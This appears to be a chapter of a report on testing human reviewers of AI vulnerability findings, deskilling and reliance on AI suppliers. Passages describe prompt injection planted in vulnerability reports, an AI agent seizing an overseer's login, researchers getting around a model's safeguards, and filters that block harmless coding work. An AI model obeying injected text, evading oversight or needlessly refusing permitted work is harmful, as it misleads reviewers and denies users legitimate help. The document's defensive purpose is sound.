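The test coordinator first needs a collection of false findings. The best source is the AI finder's own mistakes, because they resemble the other reports in the queue. Two skilled people should separately confirm that each one is false. Reports the team has already handled won't work, because a reviewer who compares new findings with old ones would recognise them.

The coordinator adds the planted cases at random, perhaps one in every 20 items, in the same format as the other findings. The reviewer records a verdict and the evidence for it, and learns afterwards that the case was planted. Some planted cases must be real vulnerabilities, because otherwise a reviewer could pass the test by rejecting everything.

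Small tests give very rough estimates. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted false findings, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. The table gives the 95% range for someone who catches 80%, and the time required, based on an estimate of two to eight hours per report by Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation.

| Planted false findings | Caught | Plausible true detection rate | Reviewer's time |
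|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49–94% | 20–80 hours |
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% | 40–160 hours |
| 60 | 48 | 68–88% | 120–480 hours |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% | 200–800 hours |

The number of cases a test needs depends on its purpose. Five are enough to expose someone who approves everything, since a reviewer who catches 80% of false findings would miss all five only about once in 3,000 tests. Twenty can separate a good reviewer from a poor one. With a pass mark of 14, a reviewer who catches half of false findings would pass about 6% of the time, and one who catches 80% would fail about 9% of the time. Measuring a detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 60 cases. To tell reliably whether a reviewer who catches 80% is better than one who catches 70%, the team would need about 290 cases for each, so it shouldn't use these tests to rank colleagues.

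A reviewer who handles 20 reports a week, one of them planted, would need five months to complete 20 planted cases. A team of five can pool 12 planted cases each to estimate its overall rate, but the pooled result could hide one person who checks nothing.

Planting false findings also changes the reviewing it is meant to measure. If 5.8% of ordinary findings are false, adding one planted false finding to every 19 ordinary ones raises the share to about 10.5%. Reviewers who meet false findings nearly twice as often may become more alert, so their score probably overstates how well they review a queue without planted findings. This possible gain in alertness is also a reason to keep planting cases permanently.

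### Planting wrong severities and missing flaws

A wrong severity rating is harder to plant because the right rating is less certain. In a study by Tufano and colleagues, two experienced developers rated problems from one to three. They gave opposite ratings in only 5% of cases, but their weighted kappa was 0.315, on a scale where zero is chance agreement and one is perfect agreement. The coordinator should therefore use findings whose severity experts agree on and move the AI's rating by two levels, for example from low to high.

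When a test changes severity ratings to see whether reviewers catch the errors, half of the changes should lower the rating. AI finders usually overstate severity, so reviewers get plenty of practice at lowering ratings and little at raising them.

A third kind of planted case tests whether reviewers notice what a report leaves out. The report correctly describes a small bug but doesn't mention a serious flaw in the same piece of code. A reviewer who confirms only the small bug has checked the report's claim but hasn't reviewed the rest of the code. Not every review job includes looking for unreported flaws, so the team should tell reviewers beforehand whether theirs does.

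### Recording a rating before seeing the AI's

*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people over-rely on a machine's recommendation less when they have to decide before seeing it. This procedure also provides a way to measure whether reviewers still judge for themselves. The reviewer receives the finding without the AI's rating or words such as "critical", then writes down a verdict, a severity rating and one sentence of reasons. The system locks her answer and then reveals the AI's. She may change her answer, but has to say why.

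Suppose the AI's rating is wrong in 20 cases. A reviewer who rates 15 of them correctly at first but only nine after seeing the AI's ratings can judge severity but gives way when the AI disagrees with her. A reviewer who rates five correctly both before and after lacks knowledge, and hiding the AI's ratings won't help her.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) favours making people justify their decisions over showing them warnings, which lose their effect with repetition. It also notes that such measures do little for a developer who cares more about a working build than about security. A reviewer under pressure to clear a queue could write "looks correct" 40 times a day, so someone has to read some of the reasons reviewers give.

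Reviewers shouldn't see the sender's name either, at least until they have given their first verdict. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 people saw identical news comments under different labels, such as "human" or "AI", and the labels biased how they judged the comments' logic.

### Two reviewers working separately

Two people can judge the same finding without seeing each other's answers, and a third can settle any disagreement. In *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026), the researchers used this method to check AI-written tests meant to trigger known flaws. They also compared their judgements with a language model's and rechecked any that differed. The model was right only 68–79% of the time, so it couldn't have replaced either person.

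A high rate of agreement between reviewers proves little, since two people who approve everything always agree. The overlap between their rejections is more informative. If two reviewers each reject six findings out of 100 and have three rejections in common, they agree on 94 of the findings but on only half of each other's rejections.

The overlap between two reviewers' correct rejections also gives a rough estimate of how many false findings both missed. If one reviewer correctly rejects eight findings and the other six, with four in common, the estimated number of false findings is 8 × 6 ÷ 4, or 12. Together they caught ten, so they missed about two. The formula assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If both reviewers fall for the same persuasive report, the real number will be higher.

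Reviewing every finding twice takes twice as much of reviewers' time, so a team can limit second reviews to a random tenth of ordinary findings and every dismissal of a potentially severe finding.

### Explaining the flaw without the report

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors. The auditors pick a piece of work, sometimes at random, and study its code, results and history before telling anyone. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram. The meeting lasts about 90 minutes and resembles an oral examination. The contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or produce answers.

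The group passes if, for every important aspect, at least one person can explain the design, the software's behaviour and the reasons for the team's choices. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers often can't either. The auditors look for evidence that the team had this understanding when it accepted the work. They can give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and a failure stops any release that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap in its understanding. Repeated failures suspend the unit's right to release anything. Individuals face no discipline, and teams can appeal.

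If 10% of pieces of work would fail an audit, 22 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, and 44 give a 99% chance. If 25% would fail, nine audits are enough for a 90% chance and 17 for a 99% chance.

Nobody has tried the scheme. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot at a leading AI company. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting onboarding. They admit that if it found no gaps, it couldn't show whether staff understood their work or the audit was too weak to find the gaps. They suggest larger-scale software engineering as a later use and don't discuss vulnerability review.

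A security team could use a shorter version. A colleague picks a recent approval and asks the reviewer to close the report and explain from the code alone what input triggers the flaw, which check should have stopped that input, and what access the attacker needs at the start. The colleague finishes by asking what evidence would have made the reviewer reject the finding, because someone who has only memorised the AI's argument can often answer the first three questions even when the finding is false. Fifteen minutes may be enough for a single flaw, but nobody has tested this version either.

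In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 59.5% of the reviewers surveyed said that before they start reviewing AI-written code, they ask the people who sent it for safeguards such as a human's reasons, disclosure of AI use or a clear owner.

### How the tests go wrong

Reviewers learn to recognise planted cases, usually from old software versions, missing correspondence with the reporter and an unusually tidy proof of concept. The coordinator can check for this by comparing reviewers' scores on planted findings with their scores on ordinary findings that maintainers later rejected. If a team catches 90% of the planted findings and 40% of the others, it has learned to recognise which findings are planted.

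A planted report may also reach a real maintainer. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) uses curl's flood of false reports to show how automated security work can burden outsiders, and a leaked test would add a deliberately false report to that burden. The system that sends reports should therefore block every planted case, whatever the reviewer decides. Teams should plant cases only in their own queues.

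Tests can penalise slow, careful work, particularly if managers compare the scores with the number of reports closed. Tufano and colleagues found that reviewers saved no time even when the supposed AI review listed every planted problem, because they still had to understand each comment and check it in the code. A sharp fall in review time is therefore a reason to look more closely at the reviews. Reviewers should be able to answer "unproven" without losing marks if they say what they tried.

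Reviewers will also sometimes fail by chance. If ten reviewers each catch 80% of false findings and need 14 out of 20 to pass, there is about a 60% chance that at least one of them fails. A reviewer who fails should therefore take a second test before any other action is considered.

### Attacks on the review itself

Someone who knows of a serious flaw and wants to keep exploiting it would benefit if reviewers dismissed a report of it. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treat human oversight as a computer system that attackers may target. Attackers could steal an overseer's login, bribe or threaten her, change the records afterwards, or flood the system so that nobody can use it. An AI agent with poorly secured tools might itself obtain the login. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure how common such attacks are.

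Attackers can also use vulnerability reports to interfere with the review itself. A report's text, or a comment in the code, can contain instructions aimed at the AI that summarises reports for the reviewer. Reviewers can also miss a genuine report among too many plausible ones, even if nobody has broken into a system.

Ditz and colleagues recommend encryption, monitoring for intruders, and simulated attacks. They recommend training that prepares staff for manipulation and threats and gives them a safe way to report both. A review team should also keep its decision log where neither reviewers nor AI systems can edit it, and require a second person to agree before anyone dismisses a report of serious harm.

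If the system blocks everything on the list of planted cases, anyone who can edit that list can hide a real vulnerability by adding it. Two people should have to approve each entry, and someone outside the review team should compare the list with the original collection every month.

### When to change something

The thresholds below are starting points, and a team should agree on its own before it sees any results.

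| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| A reviewer confirms all of the first five planted false findings | Stop treating this person's approvals as checks, and have someone else recheck recent ones rated high or critical |
| A reviewer catches fewer than 14 of 20 | Cut the daily workload and test again. After a second failure, pair the reviewer with a skilled colleague |
| A reviewer gives up correct ratings for the AI's wrong ones in more than a quarter of cases | Hide the AI's rating until the final verdict |
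| Two reviewers share fewer than half of their rejections | Have a third person settle the differences, then clarify the threat model or the severity rules |
| A reviewer can't explain an approved finding | Hold the report or the fix until someone on the team can |
| The team scores far better on planted findings than on ordinary ones | Replace the planted cases and disregard the earlier scores |
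| The whole team catches fewer than 70% of 60 cases | Accept fewer reports or add reviewers, and recheck a random sample of past approvals |

If the whole team fails, it should also stop telling maintainers that a person has confirmed its findings. Until its scores recover, it can label those findings as unreviewed, as Anthropic does with its OSS Scanner reports.

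## Keeping the ability to find flaws without AI

A reviewer may catch every false finding in her queue and still be unable to find a flaw on her own. An organisation can lose that ability because its experts get rusty, beginners never learn, or able people leave when the work stops rewarding them. Regular practice helps rusty experts, but it doesn't get beginners hired or keep people who are bored.

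Most of the evidence comes from doctors, programmers and students. None of the studies below measured people who search for vulnerabilities, so they can suggest which arrangements are risky but not how much skill a security team will lose.

### Where beginners used to learn

In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Andreas Happe, Jürgen Cito and Jasmin Wachter argue that AI could take away the work that trains future experts. Newcomers to security have learned the trade by running basic vulnerability scans, sorting tickets and reading logs. If AI does all of this, the three researchers expect a generation that can operate powerful agents but can't work out what went wrong when an agent fails or meets a new kind of problem. They quote a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who worried that automated systems relied on the skills of former manual operators, which "later generations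 of operators cannot be expected to have". The long training also taught newcomers the ethics of the trade, which people who start with an AI agent may not learn.

AI can probably do much of this junior work. Happe and his colleagues report that research prototypes could match junior penetration testers by 2025, although Happe and Cito built one of those prototypes. The rest of their case is argument, and the evidence they cite for lost skill comes from other fields, such as medicine. They also cite an estimate that the world is short of 4.7 million security experts. We can't tell from that whether firms still hire beginners, because a firm can badly need experts and have no jobs for less experienced people.

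*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes a precedent in surgery. When robotic surgery arrived, expert surgeons controlled the procedure from a console and needed trainees less. The approved ways of learning stopped working, and some trainees found their own. Hospitals kept performing surgery, so patients would have had no reason to notice the problem with training.

But AI finders also create work that beginners could do, such as reproducing the findings in Anthropic's long queue. Beginners may therefore still have a way to train, if employers give them this work and time to learn from it. Bounties aren't a reliable substitute, now that some programmes have stopped paying.

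### Experts who stop practising

The best-known evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they then used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

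The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before their clinics introduced AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

AI may not have caused the fall. The trial randomised the use of AI, but this comparison is between two periods, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and a different mix of patients among the possible explanations. The association remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but workload is harder to rule out. In a comment republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of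 colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, though these were too rare for the study to rule out a small loss.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Their trial followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Adjusted for differences between the doctors, the less experienced group's rates before and after AI were almost the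 same.

The Norwegian trial has weaknesses too. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and all seven were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% range of 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, but it overlaps the Polish range, which goes up to 0.89, and the two studies counted different growths.

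Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If so, the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. This seems plausible, because three months is a short time for someone with decades of experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The Polish doctors may instead have searched less carefully. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI.

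A security expert who works with an AI finder every day may therefore do worse at first when it is unavailable, even if she would recover within weeks. The effect of years without practice is a separate question. Experts lose skills they don't use, with or without AI, and the researcher at Snyk admits to being "pretty rusty" with one kind of memory flaw.

### Beginners who never learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. All knew Python, but none had used Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

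People in the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and those without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research took place. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to vulnerability research. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to resolve them on their own.

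They then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how people had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
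| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as those without AI. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better scores may only show that better programmers ask better questions. An average of two people is also unreliable. The experiment lasted about an hour and tested one library. The participants were new to Trio, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

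Experiments in other fields also suggest that the design of the assistance matters. Yao describes one in high-school mathematics, where access to ChatGPT's standard interface raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on an exam taken without AI by 17%. An AI tutor that gave hints raised practice grades without that drop in exam grades. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a puzzle experiment in which people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed.

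The most relevant experiment for employers may be one Yao describes, in which practising patent lawyers used AI for three months and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers did better than the control group. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. A manager who looked only at the average would miss the juniors who had learned little.

Some beginners may even learn better with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI had better quality measures in later colonoscopies. The sample was very small and the doctors were not randomly assigned to their training, but the result is a reason not to ban AI from training altogether.

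Researchers don't know whether AI is eroding learning across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure what people learn but are small, while data from AI services cover millions of people but don't show what they learned.

### Experts who leave

An expert who resigns takes her skill with her at once, and beginners lose a teacher. The evidence for this loss is thinner than for the other two and comes mostly from personal accounts. Snyk's researcher loves writing proofs of concept but no longer considers it a good use of time, and writes that "the fun may be leaving" for researchers. The researcher also expects that AI will soon be able to reproduce seven years of past findings in a day. Shubham Shah's complaint about slow replies and Daniel Stenberg's exhausting queue suggest that the human side of the work is also getting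 worse.

AI doesn't have to make work less satisfying. Both groups in Shen and Tamkin's experiment enjoyed the task, although some people with AI said afterwards that they felt lazy and wished they had paid more attention. Yao cites a survey of 1,943 US workers in which people who thought AI complemented their own effort worked harder after its introduction, unlike people who thought it replaced their effort. The survey can't show whether the belief or the effort came first, but it suggests that experts should have some say in which work they hand over. A team whose best researcher only checks the AI's reports is likely to lose her.

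### The objection that skills always shift

Programmers have long given up old skills when better tools arrived, and few people miss those skills. For example, fuzzers took over much of the search for memory errors that people once did by reading code. Insisting on manual search might therefore seem outdated.

Giving up the manual skill was reasonable with fuzzing because people can check a fuzzer's work in other ways. Anyone can run the input it reports to confirm the flaw. People can also see which code the fuzzer never reached, which shows them where to look next. Snyk's researcher, for example, had a model build a display of how much new code a fuzzer was still reaching. This check may miss flaws in the code the fuzzer did reach, since tests can run a faulty line without catching the flaw, as they did in FFmpeg.

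A team can stop practising a skill if it can test the result without that skill. Its members don't all need to set up fuzzers by hand, as long as they can see whether the fuzzer reaches the right code. They can also let AI write most proofs of concept, because running one against the real software shows whether it works.

The objection fails for flaws that an AI finder misses. If the AI reports no flaws in a login system, no simple test can show whether the system is safe or the AI misunderstood who is supposed to have access. Somebody has to search the code, which takes the skill the team would be giving up. Yao argues more generally that losing routine skills to AI looks harmless if the tool is always available and reliable, but not where it is weak or absent.

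People who work with AI may also become worse at noticing what it misses. Yao cites research in which AI advice made each person more accurate but their answers more alike. Groups working with AI then did far worse than groups without it, because their members had lost some of the knowledge that the AI lacked.

Being able to find flaws without AI may also be part of being able to judge reports of them. Snyk's researcher started out by finding flaws that stretched across several systems, using little more than a very strong understanding of the code. Assessors need the same understanding to judge a report. The researcher expects models to learn to find such flaws, but a team will still need people who can find them unaided to tell whether the models can.

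### Practising without AI

The simplest arrangement is to schedule code review without AI. But if AI caused the fall in the Polish doctors' performance, time without it isn't enough. The doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced, and they did worse in those than they had before.

Someone who reads code for a day and finds nothing doesn't know whether there was anything to find. Some practice sessions should therefore use old versions of software with known flaws, so that reviewers can learn afterwards what they missed. Others can use current code, where reviewers might find new flaws.

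The team also has to make sure that people work unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. The problem stopped only after the researchers switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. A security team can have people search in pairs, which is more pleasant than being recorded, on a computer without access to AI.

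A method that takes less effort is to search a piece of code before opening the AI's findings on it. This extends the idea of rating a flaw before seeing the AI's rating, because the reviewer also has to find the flaw herself. She can then immediately check her findings against the AI's list, and anything she found that isn't on the list may be a flaw the AI missed. Yao describes an advertising study that supports this order of work. AI lowered the quality of experts' advertisements when it wrote the draft, but it improved other people's advertisements when it commented on a draft they had written. The method can't reveal flaws that both the reviewer and the AI missed, so it can't replace the sessions with known flaws.

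### An apprenticeship that starts with other people's findings

A beginner could start by reproducing confirmed vulnerabilities. She wouldn't learn much by searching a large program alone, because she may find nothing for months. A supervisor gives her the report but removes the proof of concept, and she has to work out how to trigger the flaw. Once she can do that reliably, the supervisor gives her only the file and the type of flaw, and later only an old version of the program. Eventually she searches current code.

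The order matters because each stage removes some help. Running the AI's own proof of concept would teach an apprentice little, since she would avoid the kind of errors that Shen and Tamkin's participants seem to have learned from. She can ask an AI to explain a concept, but it shouldn't find the flaw or write the attack for her. Every few months she should take a test without AI, because the patent lawyers' results suggest that some apprentices will fall behind while their assisted work still looks fine.

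Training material is plentiful, because every published fix identifies an old version with a known flaw. The main expense is the supervisor's time. Happe and his colleagues think individual employers can do little about the loss of junior work, and want governments to build other training routes. An employer can still run a small apprenticeship, but another firm may hire the apprentice as soon as she is useful.

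### Competitions and minimum practice

A competition can show who can work without AI if the organisers enforce a ban on it. A high rank in an open contest no longer does, as XBOW's success on HackerOne showed. Yao studied this difference in programming contests rather than security ones. Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, does not enforce any limit on AI. Two major student contests ban AI in both their qualifying rounds and their finals, and supervise the finals in person.

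Yao followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025 and linked some of them to the student contests. Yao couldn't see whether they used AI, so looked for likely traces of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users who weren't in the student contests, those with stronger traces tended to improve slightly more slowly, by about 6% for each standard deviation. Among contest participants, the link was smaller and not statistically significant. Among people who had started in the AI era and reached one of the finals, those who shifted more towards these traces tended to have somewhat higher team scores there, though that result is borderline.

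Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI admit people who practise with AI and exclude those who rely on it instead of practising. If so, the contests select skilled people and may not train anyone. But they still give people a reason to practise properly. Chess players have trained for years with computers they can't use in contests. Yao cites research in which this training raised ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players.

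Security competitions could follow the same model, with teams in one room attacking deliberately flawed software or searching it for flaws. They would help employers identify able beginners, and experts might enjoy them. But contest problems are usually small and known to have a solution, so a winner may still struggle with a large program that might contain no serious flaw.

Aviation has a simpler rule for people already in a job. US regulations let pilots carry passengers only if they have personally flown three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. A security team could similarly require anyone who approves the dismissal of a potentially severe finding to have done three searches without AI in the past quarter, and an auditor could check this in minutes.

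The comparison with pilots is limited because a pilot knows at once whether a landing went well, while a searcher may never learn what she missed. An autopilot also normally sounds an alarm when it disconnects, but an AI finder gives no warning when it overlooks a flaw. Requiring a set number of searches therefore ensures that people practise, but not that they are skilled, so at least one of the three searches should use code with known flaws.

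### What a tenth of a team's time costs

A team of ten people who each work 1,600 hours a year would reserve 1,600 hours a year in total, the equivalent of one full-time job. That is about one week per person per quarter, which could be divided as follows.

| Activity | Hours per person each quarter | Team hours each year |
|---|---|---|
| Searching current code without AI | 20 | 800 |
| Searching old code with known flaws | 8 | 320 |
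| Searching code before reading the AI's findings on it | 8 | 320 |
| Preparing tests and teaching beginners | 4 | 160 |
| Total | 40 | 1,600 |

At about $72 an hour, the rate implied by Contrast Security's estimate of review costs, this comes to roughly $115,000 a year. The team also gives up 200 to 800 report reviews, at two to eight hours each. If its members were already busy 80% of the time, the same reports would now fill 89% of their remaining hours. In the simple model with one reviewer and day-long reviews, the average wait would double from four working days to eight. The wait would be shorter with ten people sharing a queue, but the team should still reduce its intake before starting the practice, or people will cancel the practice whenever the queue grows.

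### Measuring whether the reserve still works

The team should measure its unaided skill before it starts using an AI finder, or as soon as possible if it already uses one. Each quarter, everyone searches old code containing five known flaws that they are unlikely to have read about. The team then has 50 chances to find a flaw each quarter, or 200 a year. If it finds half of them, the 95% confidence interval is 36–64% for one quarter and 43–57% for the year.

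A fall from 50% one year to 35% the next would be statistically significant about 87% of the time, but a fall to 40% would be significant only about half the time. Both estimates assume that the flaws are equally difficult each year. Budzyń and colleagues needed 1,443 examinations to detect a fall of six points, so a team of ten could easily miss a loss of that size. The team should look at the trend over several years and at individual people, particularly beginners.

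Results on current code show whether the reserve finds flaws that the AI misses. Suppose the team confirms 12 vulnerabilities in 800 hours of unaided search, and an AI finder that scanned the same code separately reported nine of them. The team found three that the AI missed, which works out to about 267 hours of work per flaw, at a cost of about $19,000. That is expensive for minor flaws but could be worth paying if even one is serious.

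If the team finds nothing new, either the code has few flaws left or the team has lost some of its skill. The tests with known flaws help to tell which. A team that still finds half of the known flaws can reasonably move to code that has been searched less or spend fewer hours on the current code. A team whose test results have also fallen should stop using AI for a few weeks and take another test. If the results recover, the team was probably searching less carefully, and longer periods without AI may help. If they don't, the team needs teaching, perhaps from someone outside it.

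## Measuring and limiting dependence on a few AI systems

A security team that uses an AI system to find flaws can come to depend on the system's supplier, who can limit access, raise the price or switch the system off. The team can also come to depend on the system's method, with nobody looking for the flaws it misses. A second AI system can cover an outage but may miss the same flaws.

### How suppliers changed access in 2026

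Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations. Software makers outside the group couldn't buy access to Mythos Preview. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that this brought the total to about 200 and that Anthropic declined to name the new members. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools.

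The partners began with up to $100 million in free use. After that, Anthropic planned to charge $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) the model reads and $125 per million it writes. At those prices, a scan that reads 100 million tokens and writes 10 million costs $3,750. A team that builds its routine on free credits should check that it could afford to continue without them.

The most abrupt interruption came in June. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check nationalities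 in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so customers could fall back on an older one.

The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Everyone lost access to the model because of the ability that security teams most want from it. When Fable 5 came back, it had a stricter filter that blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users get a notice, but an automated scan may ignore it, and the team may then wrongly believe that Fable 5 searched the code.

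From the start, OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work with its model GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and companies in an existing trusted-access programme, but that OpenAI wouldn't name the companies. Other defenders were to get access later through Daybreak Blue, one of the two access tiers that OpenAI had introduced in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI also warned that its safety monitoring would sometimes stop legitimate work. If that happens when software is calling the model directly, there is no user to approve the next step, so the task ends. A team should check that an overnight scan finished before treating a lack of findings as good news.

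Access has since widened, but with more conditions. Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to more defenders in August through security companies and its verification scheme, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers. Individual maintainers can apply for the lowest tier and should hear back in two days. The middle tier is for organisations that attack systems with permission, and its reviews, which are meant to take two weeks, are running late. The highest tier has no target review time because the US government takes part.

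A team can lose this access through a clerical mistake. If an organisation exceeds the user limit on either upper tier (75 or 25 people), all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. From 15 December, the lowest tier will stop accepting API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in, so scheduled scans that still use them will fail. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Both companies have good reason for such rules, since attackers want the same abilities, but teams still have to plan for interruptions.

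### Whether an open-weight model could take over

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so no supplier can withdraw or alter it. But in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, the two models matched closed models released four and five months before them.

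The gap was larger on a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older, but V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that wasn't among the leaders when it was new. The estimate of four to seven months therefore understates how far behind V4-Pro is on long tasks.

AISI also cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Later evidence is mixed. In a joint British and American test, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder. But in an Anthropic comparison cited in *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), GLM 5.3, released in August, produced complete browser attacks in 12% of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview did so in 14%, a difference small enough to be chance.

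These mostly test how well a model attacks, and they don't show how many flaws it would find in a particular company's code. A team can test that itself by giving the fallback model old code containing flaws that the main system found and people confirmed. If the main system alone found 80 of the team's last 100 confirmed flaws and the fallback finds 60 of those 80, the team would miss about 20 flaws in 100 after losing the main system's supplier.

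The test should use unpublished flaws, because a model may have been trained on published ones. OpenAI had the same concern about Astra's perfect score on a public test of writing exploits, so it built a new test from more recent flaws. Running a fallback can be cheap. At advertised prices, one long AISI run cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The staff time needed to keep a second system ready probably costs more.

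### What AI finders miss

Nobody has a list of the flaws that AI systems miss in real software, so Lbath and colleagues, including researchers at NIST, rated AI systems by the share of their results that proved correct.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial view of dependence on a few AI systems. The researchers ran five configurations of Claude on ten small JavaScript programs, five times each, and compared the results with 44 flaws that Snyk's static analyser reports. Every configuration always found the command injections, in which a program runs a visitor's text as a system command. But all five found only about half of the path traversals, which let a visitor reach files outside the intended folder. Four of the five never found the flaws in how the programs cleaned their input.

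Running the same model again would help with some of these gaps but not all. Of 161 findings that weren't on Snyk's list, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs, so a single scan would have missed many of them. But on the largest program, the best configuration missed every path traversal flaw in all five runs.

The models could also agree on a mistake, so agreement between similar models is weak evidence that a flaw is real. In one program, all 25 runs reported a database flaw that Snyk's analyser had missed, and Tal and colleagues think it is probably real. In another, all 25 reported a database flaw in a function that prints the query but never contacts a database.

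Snyk sells the analyser and used its output as the answer key, so these figures measure agreement with Snyk's product, not the share of real flaws found. All the models also came from one company. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it compared models from several companies and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic wanted to show that Fable 5 gave attackers no special advantage, and its test covered only flaws that one model had already found. Still, the result suggests that a team that loses its supplier could switch to another model, but also that a second model may miss the same flaws as the first.

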